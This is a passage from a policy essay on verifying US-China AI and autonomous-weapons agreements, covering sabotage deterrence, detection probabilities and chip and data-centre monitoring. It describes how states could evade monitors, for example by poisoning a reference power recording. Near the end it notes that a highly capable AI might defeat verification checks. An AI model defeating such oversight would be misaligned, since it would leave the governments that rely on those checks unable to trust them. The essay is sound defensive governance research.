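Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without limiting the number of weapons, as Fujimoto and Benz explain. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters at sea, which required their warships to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions. A similar agreement on autonomous vessels could set minimum distances and require each navy to announce where its uncrewed vessels operate and, if one fires, to explain why quickly.

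IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* suggests adapting channels the two countries' armed forces already have, including a defence telephone link and regular consultations on maritime safety. Military officers would deal with physical incidents, and technical and industry experts would join the other discussions. The two governments set up a dialogue in September 2026 but have not made public any such structure for it.

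Rules like these are easy to keep because a state gains little by breaking them. But they do not change the 30 in the example, so the race continues with somewhat less danger of an accident. Governments also sometimes close the channels when they need them most. In August 2022 China cancelled maritime consultations and defence policy talks with the United States to protest against the House speaker's visit to Taiwan.

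### Restraint that a rival can see

If A is clearly going to win the race, B may consider attacking before A wins. To reduce this danger, Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, though it would still build the AI. In the example, A would be trying to convince B that losing the race is worth, say, 3 to B rather than 0.

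B has good reasons to doubt A's promise. A promise backed by A's reputation works only if A would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and a state with overwhelming superiority might not care much about its reputation. A's next leader may also have different aims. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend as much to avoid being attacked before it finished its project.

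Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word. For example, A could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, although the assets might look trivial compared with what A could gain. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave. However, developers can't yet make models follow such documents reliably, and B would still have to find out whether A had other, undisclosed models.

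Restraint is more useful if B is unsure whether AI can bring dominance, or whether A would abuse it. B then needs only enough reassurance to decide that war is not worth the risk.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers may soon deter each other without any agreement. A state would not begin a project that could give it dominance, because it would expect a rival to disable the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say they are describing a situation that may arise and how to keep it stable, not advocating attacks.

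*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says sabotage of AI development could escalate from cyberattacks to corrupting a model during training and finally to destroying data centres or chip factories. Its precedents are Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and US cyberattacks on North Korea's. None of these cases shows how a nuclear-armed equal would respond, because Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States.

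Deterrence by sabotage also requires each side to see what the other is building and to be able to stop it. A side threatened with sabotage could hide its project and protect it better, making both harder. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. The side threatening sabotage could also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance.

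The proposal's main advantage is that it works without trust or a treaty. But B would have to rely on spies for information that inspectors could provide under an agreement, and a mistake could start a war.

### A pause or a ban

Some AI company employees want governments to prepare for a slowdown in AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the employees signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. The signatories said these tools do not exist yet (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

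*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict or prohibit large-scale AI training but let people keep using existing models. A technical body would monitor AI chips.

If A feared a catastrophe enough, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, it would value finishing first at less than 10 and would only have to worry that B was less afraid.

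A ban also preserves the current ranking, which is a problem if A is ahead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In the example, B might value such a limit at only 3 and prefer to race for a payoff of 4. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions, which would make racing less attractive to B. The threat might work, but it might also convince B that A is hostile. A could instead make the limit more attractive, for example by letting B catch up to an agreed ceiling or giving it access to A's models for medicine and science, but A would lose part of its lead.

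### An agency, and the failure of the Baruch Plan

In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Two months earlier a candidate to succeed him had called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons (AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)). The nuclear comparison suggests either an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or a joint project that would do the most dangerous work for its members.

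Governments considered a joint project for nuclear energy in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect countries for secret work, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

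The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before controls. It also refused to give up the veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

A and B would also disagree about the order of the steps. If B had to open its data centres while A kept its best models, B would reveal its weaknesses and remain behind. If A had to delete its models first, it would lose its lead before knowing whether B had hidden any of its own. They could move in small matched steps, each opening some facilities and placing some chips under seal at every stage. But A can't give up half of a model's capability the way it could dismantle half its bombs.

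An inspectorate would require less of states than the Baruch Plan did, since each state would keep its own industry. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, still considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

Later nuclear talks offer a more encouraging precedent. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed only on how many on-site inspections to allow each year under a complete ban on nuclear tests (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without inspections on the other's territory, but left underground tests out of the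 ban.

### How likely and how quick detection has to be

Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching B's secret project in time. If they catch it, the agreement ends and both countries race, which leaves B with 4. Cheating is worth 30(1 − p) + 4p = 30 − 26p to B and complying is worth 10, so B does better by complying if p is more than about 77%.

The probability of detection needed to make B comply depends on how much B expects to gain by cheating. If a successful secret project were worth 14, a 40% chance of detection would be enough, but if it were worth 100, the chance would have to be above about 94%. Penalties can compensate for weak inspections. If sanctions reduced B's payoff if caught from 4 to −20, the required probability would fall from 77% to 40%, provided B believed that other countries would impose the sanctions.

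Detection also protects A if B cheats anyway. If A intended to comply and there were no inspections, it should sign only if it thought the chance of B cheating was below 60%. With a 90% chance of detecting cheating, A could sign even if it thought that chance was as high as about 94%. Good verification therefore lets governments make agreements with rivals they hardly trust.

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to respond. Suppose A needs three months to restart its own programme, and inspectors have the same chance of discovering B's project each month. The table shows the chance that inspectors find it at least three months before B finishes.

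| Length of B's secret project | 10% chance of discovery each month | 30% chance each month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 61% | 96% |
| 6 months | 27% | 66% |

Only the 96% is high enough to deter B if it expects to gain 30. If B's engineers halve the length of the project, the same inspectors no longer deter B.

### Weapons with a setting that nobody can see

Suppose countries A and B agree that a person must approve every attack by a loitering munition. B's inspectors visit A's depot and find that the munitions wait for an operator's approval. That evening, A's technicians load software that lets them attack without approval, and the munitions look the same as before. This secret change takes an hour, so even monthly inspections would give B no useful warning.

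Test records would help a little. They can show that the supervised mode works, but not that there is no other mode. An army takes a risk if it goes to war with an autonomous mode it has never tested, so A and B could restrict tests of autonomous modes and send observers to each other's test ranges, though neither could observe tests that the other ran in simulation.

Logs could settle some disputes after a strike. Each munition could record what its sensors detected and when the operator approved the target. The state that launched the munition would immediately give the other state a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the other state later questioned the strike, it would receive the log and could check it against the fingerprint. This would stop the launching state from rewriting the log afterwards, but not from programming the munition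 to record an approval that nobody gave.

Physical inspections are most useful for confirming that a weapon lacks a particular part. A munition with no camera or other target sensor can't recognise a truck, whatever software its owner loads. But armies want cameras on drones so that pilots can see, and onboard computers to protect the drones against jamming.

All of these checks would reveal military secrets. B would learn from test records and logs how far A's sensors can see and which disguises fool them, and could use that knowledge in a war. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) predicts that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political challenges.

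Rivals might accept weak checks on weapons because cheating on one kind of munition brings a much smaller advantage than secretly building superintelligence. The mine ban treaty, for example, relies mainly on states' own reports. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

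Large-scale AI training is easier to check than a weapon's software because it needs a lot of equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Only a few companies can make such chips, so the parties to an agreement could register each one at the factory and compare the register with what inspectors find in data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) because they doubt that anyone could reliably find a secret data centre. Inspectors could also seal unused chips. The draft treaty on superintelligence cites the more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities as a precedent.

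Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are used for. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to find out: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The last three could start soon because they need little new technology.

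In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes equipment that rivals could add to existing data centres. A check on B's data centre with network taps and power meters could work like this:

1. B declares what its chips are doing, for instance answering customers' questions with a particular model.
2. A tap on the cables copies the traffic and keeps only a fingerprint of it.
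3. The inspectors pick some of the recorded work at random.
4. B supplies the data for that work to a sealed computer that neither side can secretly control, which repeats the calculation and compares the fingerprints.
5. Power meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used.

If 20% of B's declarations were false, a random check of ten would catch at least one about 89% of the time. If only 1% were false, inspectors would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching one. Random checks are therefore good at catching the large diversions that matter most.

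Two rival countries would each suspect equipment that the other had built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using simple optical splitters and joint coin flips, so that neither country has to trust the other's processors. The design is still schematic, though a summary of the paper estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

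A cruder method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, whereas a finished model can run on a small group of chips. The draft treaty would allow such limits as a way to distinguish training from use.

### What researchers have demonstrated

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on verification technology. They have shown that training leaves physical traces that are hard to disguise. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings, such as power draw and temperature, on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised cases, which it had not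 seen before. It detected at least 99.6% of training that ran on several chips at once. This is encouraging because large projects need many chips, though the biggest test used only eight. The method also requires hardware that stops the operator from falsifying the readings.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. He recorded the current during the declared work and had a monitor flag anything different. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training he hid among ordinary work, usually within about three seconds.

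The monitor's weak point was the reference recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a recording of about 28 minutes, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. If B controlled the chips while A's inspectors made the recording, B could add training to it and keep them from detecting such hidden training once monitoring began. Inspectors can test the monitor by deliberately running some training, but that would not have exposed the problem here, because the monitor still flagged training that ran openly.

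False alarms would also multiply with the number of chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours, and at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could limit their work by investigating only when many chips raise an alarm together, as chips should during a large training run, but nobody seems to have tested this in a full-size data centre.

Other projects address secrecy. The non-profit OpenMined worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic to show how different parties can inspect the code that carries out a check, according to Lawfare. The parties can confirm that the program keeps only the result they agreed on, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever he sees. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is building a system to record and repeat calculations on a rack of chips,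 and another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo makes such equipment, so it has an interest in presenting the approach as feasible.

None of these methods is ready to verify compliance with a treaty. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, while Harack and colleagues think a serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, want research on tools that both countries would trust. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them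 reopen. This is a strong reason to develop the tools early, because a country gives up much less under a limit that stops only dangerous training than under one that stops everything.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Monitoring a data centre is useless if the monitored party trains its models somewhere else. The fingerprinting design does not cover undeclared facilities, and neither does Cankaya, who regards them as more of a political problem than a technical one.

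Small errors in the register could matter a great deal. If B owned five million advanced chips and the register missed 2% of them, 100,000 would be unaccounted for. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs. A site housing all of them would use about 140 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and satellites would have a good chance of detecting its power lines and heat.

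Better algorithms would make violations of an agreement easier to hide. Suppose a result now takes about 100,000 chips a month to produce, and the computing needed falls to a third each year. After three years, the same result would take a month with about 3,700 chips and 5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. An agreement would have to lower its threshold repeatedly and cover more companies, or else restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

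The line between training and use is also becoming less clear. Developers improve models by having them attempt many problems and learn from the results, and much of that computing looks like ordinary use. A model may also do AI research while it appears to be answering questions. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies report how much computing they devote to AI research, safety research and outside customers, with auditors checking the figures. Companies could begin this before any treaty exists. The audited reports would show a country that a rival's main laboratory had slowed its research, but not what the rival was doing on chips outside the audit.

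More capable AI could make agreements easier to verify or easier to evade. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could monitor arms control agreements, for instance by finding a hidden site in satellite images. But Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI system could not defeat.

### The military exemption in civilian agreements

Several of the main civilian AI agreements leave out military use:

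- **The EU's AI Act (2024)** does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- **The Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024)** excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- **The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI**, which the General Assembly created in 2025, cover only the non-military domain.

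Governments accept civilian AI rules more readily if their armed forces are exempt, and they can still negotiate on weapons in separate talks. When Guterres asked for an AI framework in November 2026, he also called for action against autonomous weapons. But the CCW talks do not cover large-scale AI training, so a military project to train an AI model can fall outside both sets of rules.

Letting each country exclude military sites from inspection would ruin the agreement between A and B. B could move 100,000 chips to an army base and legally train AI models there. A would have no violation to report, and would probably assume the worst about what was happening inside.

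Nuclear inspections have a similar but smaller gap. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from normal IAEA safeguards to fuel a submarine if it first makes an arrangement with the agency and does not use the uranium in a weapon. A and B could likewise let their armies use models that had passed an agreed inspection, but require military sites that train models to follow the same limits as civilian ones. Inspectors would not have to see how an army used a model, but both governments would have to let them count the chips on military bases.
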